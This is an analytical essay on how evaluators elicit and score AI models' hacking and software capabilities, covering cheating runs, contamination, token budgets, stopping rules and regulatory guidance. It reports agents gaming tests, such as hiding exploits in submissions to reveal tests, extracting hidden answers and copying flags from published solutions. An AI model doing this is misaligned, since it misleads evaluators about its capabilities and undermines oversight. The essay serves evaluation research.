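When a model cheats often, the way testers score those runs can affect the result more than anything else about the test. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% success on tasks that involve software work, not hacking. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

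| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, AISI's estimate for frontier models on cyber tasks rose sevenfold when the institute raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million.

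Each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated has a bias. Counting them as failures may make the estimated time horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if the shortcut had not been there. Counting them as successes treats reading an answer as equal to days of work. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs would also make it look too capable.

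METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. Testers could get a better estimate by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, if the schedule allows.

### Answers from training, the internet or the test itself

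A model can also score too high without breaking any rule if it saw the task or its solution in training, which researchers call contamination. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared agents on reused exercises from past hacking competitions and on new ones from five live competitions. The agents, which ran on older models such as GPT-4.1, solved 14.4% of the reused exercises and 6.3% of the new ones.

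The new exercises may have been harder. To check for contamination, Lee and colleagues reran the old ones with an instruction not to use any prior knowledge of the assignment. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This drop also suggests contamination, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have kept models from using legitimate general knowledge.

Internet access had a clearer effect. A web search tool raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, mostly by copying flags directly. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

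Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, traced how six models obtained flags on 240 exercises from four benchmarks. For each run, they used the log to find where the flag first appeared, and language models to judge whether the agent had attacked the target by then. Of the 1,056 flags recovered, 72.9% followed an attack. The models worked out another 10.9% through reasoning that people then checked. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

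The models recovered a flag in about 76% of the runs that Milner and colleagues could evaluate. Their strict score counts only flags that followed an attack, which lowers the success rate to about 55%. That seems too strict, because working out a secret by reasoning can be the purpose of a cryptography exercise. Including flags found by such reasoning brings the rate to about 64%, so ordinary scoring overstated success by about 12 percentage points.

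In 151 cases, the exercise had exposed the flag where the agent could read it without an attack, far more than the 17 cases of contamination, in which the model remembered the flag or looked it up. The share of recovered flags that were unsupported ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31% on Cybench, so no single correction would suit every score. The study also stopped each attempt at $3, which probably made its scores too low in other cases.

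The same fault in a test can raise or lower a score. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target because of a network problem, so it found the competition organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. Without internet access, the run would probably have failed for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

Contamination can affect the strongest models too. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI thinks exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. On one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw from 2023, so it recalled another from 2024 and used that to run its own code. Recalling known flaws would be useful against outdated software, but it is little evidence of how Astra would do against a flaw that nobody has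 written about.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws while being tested. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a web article about the release, reports that Astra scored 39% on the new version. The drop from 100% may exaggerate the effect of contamination, because the newer flaws could be harder to exploit and the two scores may use different measures.

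OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on Astra's capability. That is true when the successes are valid. But a score inflated by memorization is not a lower bound on Astra's ability to exploit new flaws, and may be well above it.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) avoided published solutions by testing seven AI systems in five software environments with flaws that had no public advisory or fix. The systems' average attack scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 out of 1. Three other systems succeeded on 161, 167 and 201 of 209 publicly disclosed flaws. The models, tasks and scoring differed, so contamination may explain only part of the gap. But the results are a good reason not to assume that success on published flaws carries over to unpublished ones.

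### Planted flaws and clear signs of success

A test can be free of contamination and still be easier than a real attack. In HonestCyberEval, for example, testers plant a flaw in a program and show the model the section of code that contains it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that a real attacker doesn't get this help, but that a failure is still informative. If a model cannot exploit a flaw after being shown where it is, it is even less likely to find and exploit it unaided.

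A planted flaw also guarantees that the task has a solution, so it makes sense for the model to keep trying. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw. Mistakes in the setup can also make a test easier, as the router error in Zero Energy did.

Some hints are realistic, however. ExploitBench gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and attackers can often get both once a developer publishes a fix. A high score on such a test may be a fair guide to how well the model can attack systems that haven't installed the fix, but it doesn't show that the model can find unknown flaws.

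The flag also helps the model by confirming that the attack has worked. A hacking exercise rejects an incorrect flag, whereas the GTG-1002 attackers had to check Claude's claims themselves.

### What changes when someone defends the network

Because its ranges had no active defenders, AISI could not say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how defenders affect an AI attacker's success. On undefended networks, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100%. In scenarios with AI defenders that closed security holes, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack, it ranged from 0% to 55%.

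The two ranges cover different sets of scenarios, so comparisons on the same network are more informative. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when the networks were undefended and none against the most effective defence. In a separate business network, a defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier speed.

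These results probably show more protection than most companies have. In one defence strategy, a single agent fully controlled every machine and could change them all at once. The attacker had only 60 minutes on the 6- and 30-machine networks, whereas a real intruder could wait for a quieter moment. The lead researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in AI defence.

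A poor defender may be no better than none. In the business network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Success on an undefended range is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would go against a company with a good security team, but it may be a reasonable guide for a company with a bad one.

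*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on networks whose machines ran protective software. The models could adapt their attacks to it, but the paper concluded in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that they were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers".

### Capability, access and harm

People who disagree about cyber tests often conflate three questions: what the model can do with its safeguards off, what users can get the released product to do, and how much harm results. A test that gives an accurate answer to one of these questions can still be misleading about another.

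Scores measured with safeguards off usually overstate what ordinary users can get a model to do, and some tests of safeguards do too. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in the Astra system card target the main model without the separate classifiers that protect the released product, so a jailbreak that works in these tests may not work for a customer.

Harm also depends on how many people attack, what they would have achieved without the model, and how well their targets are defended. Suppose a model breaks into an undefended test network in 80% of runs, which is all the test measures. If the model's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse it, and defenders stop three-quarters of the attacks that remain, only 1% of all attempts succeed. That is far below the test score, but a million attempts would still lead to 10,000 break-ins.

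*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that capability measures do not estimate how likely a real incident is. Data on real attacks is little help in estimating that likelihood, because the available sources rarely show whether a change in attacks is due to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Defenders can also use the models, which may reduce the harm. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, AI systems scored higher at repairing flaws than at exploiting them in two of the five environments, and lower in the other three. After a defender had blocked the first exploit, another one still worked in 92 of 524 tests (18%). The tests were not independent, so this rate is only a rough guide, but the results show that a repair can pass its first check and still leave the software open to attack.

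One test can both understate a model's capability and overstate the harm it could do, as with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, the benchmark of real software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which normally limits what such code can reach. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

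Astra was capable of more than this result showed. OpenAI's experts gave the model a browser's source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but didn't suggest how to attack the browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then realised that their version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release. It succeeded 12 hours later. The two tests may have used different browsers, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the extra effort.

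The same Irregular result would be a misleading forecast of harm. With the sandbox on, the JavaScript flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control of the browser. Irregular was also reporting the flaws so that developers could fix them, and OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards on the public version of Astra. These protections would matter much less if someone stole the model's weights, or got past the safeguards before users installed the fixes.

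## Deciding how much elicitation effort is enough

After discarding invalid successes, testers have to decide how long to keep looking for valid ones. Failure can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so they need another reason to stop. They can stop once they have tried as hard as a particular attacker would, or once more effort no longer brings more successes.

### Matching a stated attacker

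*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The developer describes each risk by naming an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In one example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The concern is that the model could let this person work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. Testers therefore need to know how well apprentices do on the same tasks, and whether the model can match them, alone or with a person's help.

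Goemans and colleagues would start with the attacks that require the least skill, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference can fail, because a model may find different things hard than people do. ARTEMIS, for example, outscored most of the professionals but missed a serious flaw that most of them found.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a matched test, sometimes called human-bounding elicitation, needs only a red team with at least as much skill, time, money and access as the people who might misuse the model. Testers then compare two groups of people, which is easier than judging a model's hidden limits.

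Suppose the attacker is a criminal group of three experienced hackers who could spend six months on a target, or about 380 person-days. Testers with three weeks, or 15 working days, would need about 25 people of similar skill to match that effort. Even then, they wouldn't fully match it, because some work has to happen in sequence. At the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy, three weeks allow about 12 consecutive runs, while six months allow the criminals about 100, with time to learn from each failure before starting the next run.

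A team matched to one group also represents only that group. If 500 such groups each have a 1% chance of finding a working method, the team would miss it 99% of the time, but about five of the groups would succeed. Testers who want to cover all 500 groups have to match the groups' combined effort.

A tester's budget has to match an attacker's in kind as well as in amount. Wei and colleagues distinguish the computing power an attacker uses during an attack from what the attacker uses beforehand to improve the agent. A tester who matches only the first leaves out fine-tuning and most work on the scaffold. Their limit of eight hours on one processor is precise enough for others to repeat, but they chose it to show how much even a very small budget can improve an agent, not to estimate what a real group could afford.

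The match between the red team and likely attackers weakens when tools improve after release. The team can use every published tool that amateurs can on the day of the test, but a year later attackers will have newer ones, and no developer can hire a team that anticipates everything other researchers will invent. For example, a team that perfectly matched GPT-4 Turbo's likely attackers before Naptime would no longer have matched them afterwards.

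### Stopping when the success curve flattens

Testers can also use the results to decide when to stop. If doubling the token budget hardly raises the success rate, another doubling may not be worth the cost. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope of the success curve at the token cap, which testers can use as a stopping rule. They count growth of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget as weak, a cut-off they call a "descriptive convention".

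A test might allow five attempts at each of 71 tasks, 355 in total, with each attempt capped at 50 million tokens. If 200 attempts succeed within 25 million tokens and 214 within 50 million, the success rate rises from 56.3% to 60.3%. Dividing the gain of 3.9 percentage points by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives a slope of about 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, 500 million tokens would bring the success rate to about 73%, so 50 million is too early to stop.

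Now suppose that no attempt succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens, so the measured slope is zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be high enough to produce about three successes on average in 355 attempts, which would mean a slope of 2.8, nearly three times the cut-off. Testers would need about 1,000 attempts with no success in that interval to bring that figure below 1. This calculation treats attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater when testers attempt the same tasks repeatedly.

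The rule is much weaker for a single cyber range. With ten runs, a single late success raises the slope from zero to 33, so the verdict can depend on one lucky run. Testers can get more information by plotting the number of steps completed.

A curve is also flat before the first success. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so testers who capped their runs at 20 million and counted only complete attacks would have recorded no successes at either 10 million or 20 million. The rule would have led them to stop just before the successes began. Testers should therefore apply the rule only after some attempts have succeeded, and even then a flat curve may reflect a poor scaffold.

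AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that still give a meaningful result. It plans to find them by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reach rises only when the model solves new tasks, whereas an average success rate can also rise because the model solves the same tasks more reliably. If reach has levelled off, testers have probably found most of the tasks the model can solve with the scaffold they used, even if they don't yet know how reliably it solves them.

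Requiring two successes in five attempts would miss many rare abilities. A model that solves a task 10% of the time would meet that requirement only about 8% of the time, but an attacker using it with 30 tries would have a 96% chance of solving the task at least once. AISI also hopes to forecast results at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets, but when a task needs tens of millions of tokens before the first success, the smaller runs may provide little data to extrapolate from.

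### Stopping repeats when an estimate is precise

Testers can free part of the testing budget for longer runs by cutting unnecessary repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free program that tracks a credible interval for the success rate, the range in which the rate probably lies given the results so far. The main rule in the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), is to stop when U − L < δ, where U and L are the upper and lower ends of the interval and δ is a width the tester chooses. The program also stops if the interval no longer changes. It applies these rules both to repeats of one task and to the number of tasks in a group.

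In AISI's trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, so they don't show how much it would save on long cyberattacks.

A precise estimate can still be misleading if the token budget is too small. A model that always fails at 2.5 million tokens soon produces a narrow interval near zero, even if it would succeed at 50 million. Testers can also miss rare successes by stopping after too few runs. If a tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, 28 straight failures are enough to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but it still includes a success rate of nearly one in ten. optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, which protects against stopping too soon but doesn't help if each run is cut too short.

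The savings are most useful if testers spend them on longer runs. With 355 planned attempts at $10 each, a 57% saving would free about $2,000. At the same price per token, that would pay for about 20 attempts with ten times the token budget.

### The cost of each success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one of its challenges, involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In another, where the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable.

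An attacker might pay even less. In the network challenge, successful attempts cost only $7.15 on average, because they ended once they reached the goal, while failures could run for up to 1,000 turns. If every success had cost less than $10, an attacker who gave up on each attempt once it had cost $10 would have paid at most about $240 per success, a quarter of the published figure.

AISI suggests looking for the token budget at which this measure is lowest. With a very small budget, successes are so rare that each one is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost per success at first, but the cost rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on selections of difficult tasks.

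In AISI's own example, which shows the weakness of this advice, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. AISI's runs under the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If cost is proportional to tokens, a 2-million-token run costs about $0.40.

| Token budget | Success rate | Assumed cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
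| 50 million | 30% | $10 | About $33 |

The smaller of these two budgets has the lower cost per success, so testers who chose it would report a success rate of 5% instead of 30%. But a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars would gladly pay $33. The lowest point on the cost curve shows where each success costs least, but the model may be able to do much more at a higher price.

The averages also don't show how successes are spread across tasks. A tester could make 25 short attempts for the price of one long one. If each short attempt had a 5% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts per task would solve 72% of the tasks, far more than one long attempt would. But if the model always solved the same 5% of tasks and never the rest, repeating the short attempts would not solve any more. Testers therefore need to calculate the cost per success for each task.

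A safer rule would be to keep raising the token budget until an additional success costs more than the attacker would pay. In AISI's illustration, going from 2 million to 50 million tokens adds $9.60 to the cost of an attempt and 25 percentage points to the success rate, or about $38 per additional success. If the trend continued, doubling the budget to 100 million tokens would cost about $186 per additional success. Most criminals could still afford that, so a test of what they could do should not stop at 50 million tokens.

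Irregular recommends basing the cutoff for elicitation effort on the resources of the relevant attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) presents results by budget, counting a Cybench exercise as solved only if the model spent no more than the given amount on tokens. Readers can then look up how many exercises the model solves within a particular attacker's budget. Success on these exercises rose steadily with spending.

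Irregular limits its argument to attackers who have many possible targets and lose little when they fail. A state agency attacking one well-guarded network may get only a few attempts before defenders notice. For that attacker, the chance of success on the first attempt matters more than the average cost.

### When no attempt succeeds

If the model never succeeds, testers can't calculate a cost per success. Irregular recommends that they report how much they spent before stopping, both on running the model and on helping it with tools or people. A task that the model hasn't solved after $10,000 is very different from one that the testers abandoned after $2.

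The rule of three makes this comparison more exact, although Irregular does not apply it. If n attempts at a cost of c each all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. The cost per success is then at least c ÷ (3/n), or nc/3, a third of the total spent. After spending $10,000 without a success, testers can be fairly confident that a success would cost an attacker at least $3,300 on average. After spending $2, they can only put the minimum at 67 cents. To support a claim that an attack would cost at least $100,000, they would have to spend about $300,000 without a success.

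That minimum applies only to the method the testers used. An attacker with a better scaffold could pay far less, so Irregular recommends adding a buffer for such differences.

### Opening the search to outsiders

A team can't find out what a different method would achieve by spending more on its own methods. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) let outside teams compete to get the most out of AI agents. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran AI tracks at two hacking competitions in March 2025.

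The first competition had 403 registered teams, 20 exercises and a time limit of 48 hours. Palisade had set the difficulty so that one of its agents would solve about half of the exercises, but that agent solved 14. Four other agents solved 19, and the fastest of these placed 20th, in the top 5%. The prizes totalled $7,500.

The second competition had 8,129 teams and 62 exercises. Only two AI teams took part, entering four agents in total. The best agent, CAI, solved 20 exercises and placed 859th, roughly the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the exercises required working with outside machines, which Palisade's scaffolds could not do. If Palisade had been the only tester, the best AI result would have been five exercises instead of 20.

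The first competition also shows why hours of work are a poor measure of effort. One entrant spent 17 hours on an agent and CAI's developers spent about 500, but both agents solved 19 exercises. The exercises may have been too easy to show what the extra hours achieved. CAI later did best in the harder competition, which the 17-hour agent did not enter.

The $7,500 also doesn't reflect the full cost, because the entrants paid for their own work. At an assumed $100 an hour, CAI's 500 hours would have cost $50,000, although its developers could also use the agent elsewhere.

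The result of such a competition depends heavily on who enters. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although another joined uninvited. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these firms serve particular customers or already have a reputation from bug bounty programmes, which pay for reported flaws. Criminals with good methods have even less reason to reveal them.

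A developer also can't safely give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model with its safeguards off, so competitions are better suited to models that are already public. For unreleased models, institutes can buy outsiders' methods instead. In November 2024, AISI announced a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds, which its own staff could use on models that outsiders aren't allowed to access.

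### Retests and safety margins

Attackers' tools keep improving, so a developer has to decide how long a test result stays valid. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to monitor how people use the model and how attacks in general are changing. Their template relies on this monitoring for entirely new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance. They also want a written procedure for revising the safety argument when circumstances change.

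Retests can make up for an early underestimate only while the developer can still restrict the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect that developers may need more foresight when they argue that an open model is safe.

A safety margin allows for improvements that haven't happened yet. Evaluators could set part of it using the slope of the success curve, though this method is an inference from two of the measures above. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. A tenfold fall in price would let an attacker buy ten times as many tokens for the same money, so the expected gain in success rate is the slope of the curve per tenfold increase in tokens.

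In AISI's illustration, the success rate rises by 25 percentage points over a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. If prices fall tenfold in a year, a model that succeeds 30% of the time today might then reach 48% for the same money. A developer with a threshold of 45% should therefore already prepare the stronger safeguards.

This covers only cheaper tokens. A developer could allow for better scaffolds by running last year's model in this year's scaffold and adding the observed gain to the margin, but one year's gain may not predict the next. A margin large enough for a gain like Naptime's would put almost every model over the threshold, so the test could not distinguish between them. For a closed model, a moderate margin with frequent retests is more practical. For an open-weight model, the developer may have to accept a large margin or keep the weights private.

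### Records for open-ended red-teaming

Open-ended red-teaming produces no success curve, but the experts can still keep a record that lets readers judge how thorough the search was. The record suggested below extends Irregular's advice on reporting the money spent on runs and human help, but it is not an established standard.

| What to record | What readers can learn from it | How it can mislead |
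|---|---|---|
| Person-days, with each person's skills | Whether the team was comparable to the stated attacker | Some people achieve in 17 hours what others achieve in 500 |
| Strategies tried, with the reason for abandoning each | Which methods nobody tested | The list includes only ideas that the team had |
| New findings per day | Whether the search was still productive at the end | A long attack may produce nothing until the last day |
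| Experts' estimates of what more time would bring | Whether the testers expected further progress | The experts may be overconfident or too cautious |

The most useful thing for experts to record may be why they abandoned each strategy. They could note whether they ran out of ideas, lacked a tool or ran out of time, just as optstop records why it stopped each part of an evaluation. If time was the usual reason, the failures are weak evidence of the model's limits, much like automated runs that reached their token cap.

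The number of new findings per day is the closest equivalent to a success curve. If a team makes nine findings in its first week, four in its second and one in its third, another week with the same people and methods will probably add little. But the number can be zero shortly before a breakthrough, as in Hacktron's work on the Chrome exploit, where 27 approaches failed before one worked.

Comparing the results of two teams that work separately can give a better estimate of what remains to be found. Suppose one team finds 12 ways in which the model can help an attacker, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list, so it may have found about half of everything there is to find. Since it found ten, that suggests a total of 20, of which the teams together have found 16. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method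 assumes that all findings are equally easy to make, but both teams tend to miss the difficult ones, so the real total is probably higher.

Experts' estimates are more useful if testers check them, but this requires extending some campaigns, which is expensive. Before a campaign ends, each expert could privately write down the chance that two more weeks would produce a complete attack. The organisers would then extend some randomly chosen campaigns. If the experts gave each of ten extended campaigns a 10% chance and four succeeded, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because four or more successes would happen only about 1% of the time if the estimates were right.

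Goemans and colleagues accept expert opinion as evidence alongside test results. They also want developers to write down "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support the conclusion. An exploit that a red team has half finished on the last day is a strong defeater, and a list of completed attacks would not include it.

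## What developers, institutes and regulators require of elicitation

None of the main written standards sets a minimum number of attempts or tokens for a cyber test. A European code of practice comes closest to a firm requirement. Developers who sign it must match the methods of likely attackers, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time. Most of the other documents are non-binding advice.

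### METR's early guidelines

METR published example elicitation guidelines in March 2024. Their goal is a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring testers to do all of that work first (METR, 2024). Someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and users will try approaches that the testers didn't. A developer might also have trained the model to fail the test's specific tasks without removing the underlying ability.

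Testers begin with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold they have. They then run the model on practice tasks and sort its failures by cause.

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix every case, including those in the final test |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let failures in the final test stand |
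| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it in the final test, or work on it in practice and let the remaining failures stand |

Once testers have fixed the spurious failures, they can stop practising after dealing with all the major causes of failure, or after dealing with the top five even if new kinds keep appearing. Stopping after the top five keeps the work manageable, but new failures after each repair suggest that the model is getting further each time, as a still-rising success curve would.

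METR counts a run that stopped early because of an incorrect token or time limit as a spurious failure, so testers should not record it as an inability of the model. But METR doesn't define "incorrect", so OpenAI and Pattern Labs could have argued that their 50-turn cap for GPT-5 was correct because they had chosen it on purpose.

When a run in the final test fails for a spurious reason, testers may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 20 runs and succeeds in five of the others. Its success rate is 25% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they count as successes. If the model would do equally well on the tasks it refused, the true rate is 50%. Counting refusals as successes is cautious and takes little work, but it can overstate capability as much as the usual practice of counting them as failures understates it.

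At the end, testers explain why each unsuccessful run failed and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. An outsider can check the explanations against the transcripts, and METR would ideally have another team try to beat the score. As a positive control, METR suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password.

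METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it later tested OpenAI's o1, ten days were not enough to finish even the first step, removing spurious failures, and METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

### Guidance from government institutes

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the elicitation checklist that the institute wrote in 2025. Researchers first establish a baseline and run a small pilot. They then fix obvious failures, make sure that the model uses its tools properly and try to test every prompt technique that might help. They report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the unsuccessful ones.

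AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A tester who skips elicitation may therefore get results closer to those of a much smaller model. But AISI's checklist is for its own staff, and AISI has no regulation to enforce. AISI also treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms. This is sensible because a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date, but it also means outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has done enough.

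In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. Its main safeguard against misleading elicitation is to split the test items into separate groups. Evaluators explore two to five items by hand, use 70% to 80% of the items to tune their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Without this separation, they might find a prompt that works only on the items they used to tune it.

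The split makes the final result less precise. With AISI's suite of 71 CTFs, it would leave about 14 to 21 tasks for the final score. If a model failed 14 out of 14 tasks, it might still solve up to 19% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. If it failed all 71, the upper limit would be 4%. The network notes that the split percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more.

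Cyber ranges are harder to split, because a range is one long attack. Testers could practise on one range and score the model on another, but they would need two ranges of similar difficulty. Zero Energy alone took AISI and its partners five months to build, and small evaluators can't afford two such ranges. The International Network acknowledges the cost but doesn't say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise.

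Evaluators should record the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, each setting they tried, whether the model's safeguards were on, and the methods and effects of any jailbreaks. These details would let readers separate many of the causes of underestimation, but publishing a working jailbreak also helps attackers. A developer could publish the number of attempts and the budget, and share the jailbreak methods only with a regulator or another evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

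The network's document does not cover red-teaming of safeguards, expert assessments or tests of AI agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. Most serious cyber tests therefore fall outside its formal scope. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is similarly limited because it was written for chemical and biological tests.

The American guidance is also narrow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide that CAISI released as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and opened for comment until 31 March. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a Swiss article on the draft, mentions an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent. Such a limit is meant to make comparisons fair, so that no model wins just by using more computing power.

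Like AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, such a limit can hide what the models can do. On The Last Ones, every model would probably fail with a budget of this order, even though the comparison would be fair. If evaluators copied the example because it came from a standards agency, it could become the normal budget for tests with a different purpose. The network's guidance helps because it separates comparing models fairly from finding the most each one can do. Evaluators should always score models in the same way, but for the second goal they may use different prompts and settings for each model.

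CAISI's testing depends on agreements with developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May that cover tests before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

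### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can comply by following a code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, for instance by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

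An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the companies it covers to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The code's glossary describes the state of the art as going beyond best practice. The companies must also minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adapting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts or by fine-tuning the model. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

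The code also requires developers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Their tests must also match the expected use of the model, including its scaffold and tools. A developer that sells its model inside a powerful coding agent therefore can't rely on tests in a much simpler scaffold.

The first requirement takes far more work to meet if the developer's scenarios include an intelligence service than if they include only amateurs with a subscription. The code somewhat limits the developer's choice of attackers. Its definition of cyber risk covers sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure as well as help for less capable attackers, so a developer that tested only for amateurs would leave out part of the risk.

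Both the developer's own teams and outside evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". That is four weeks, longer than METR had for any of its tests whose dates are known.

Testers spend some of that time on preparation and analysis. If these take half of it, the remaining two weeks allow only seven consecutive runs of the length that GPT-6 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy. Even if all seven failed, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. The code partly addresses this by requiring computing budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but it doesn't specify how large these budgets should be.

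The clause on time also doesn't specify which version of the model testers must have for the 20 days. A developer might count days that evaluators spent with an early checkpoint, which is what METR had for its first days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Because four weeks of testing can delay a release, developers in close competition have a reason to treat 20 days as the most they need to offer. CSET suggests that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations elsewhere in the world. A 20-day norm would improve on tests of a few days, but it would be too short for a new kind of cyber test that needs two months. Although the code allows for longer tests by requiring the time to suit the risk and the novelty of the method, the 20-day figure is easier to remember than that general principle.

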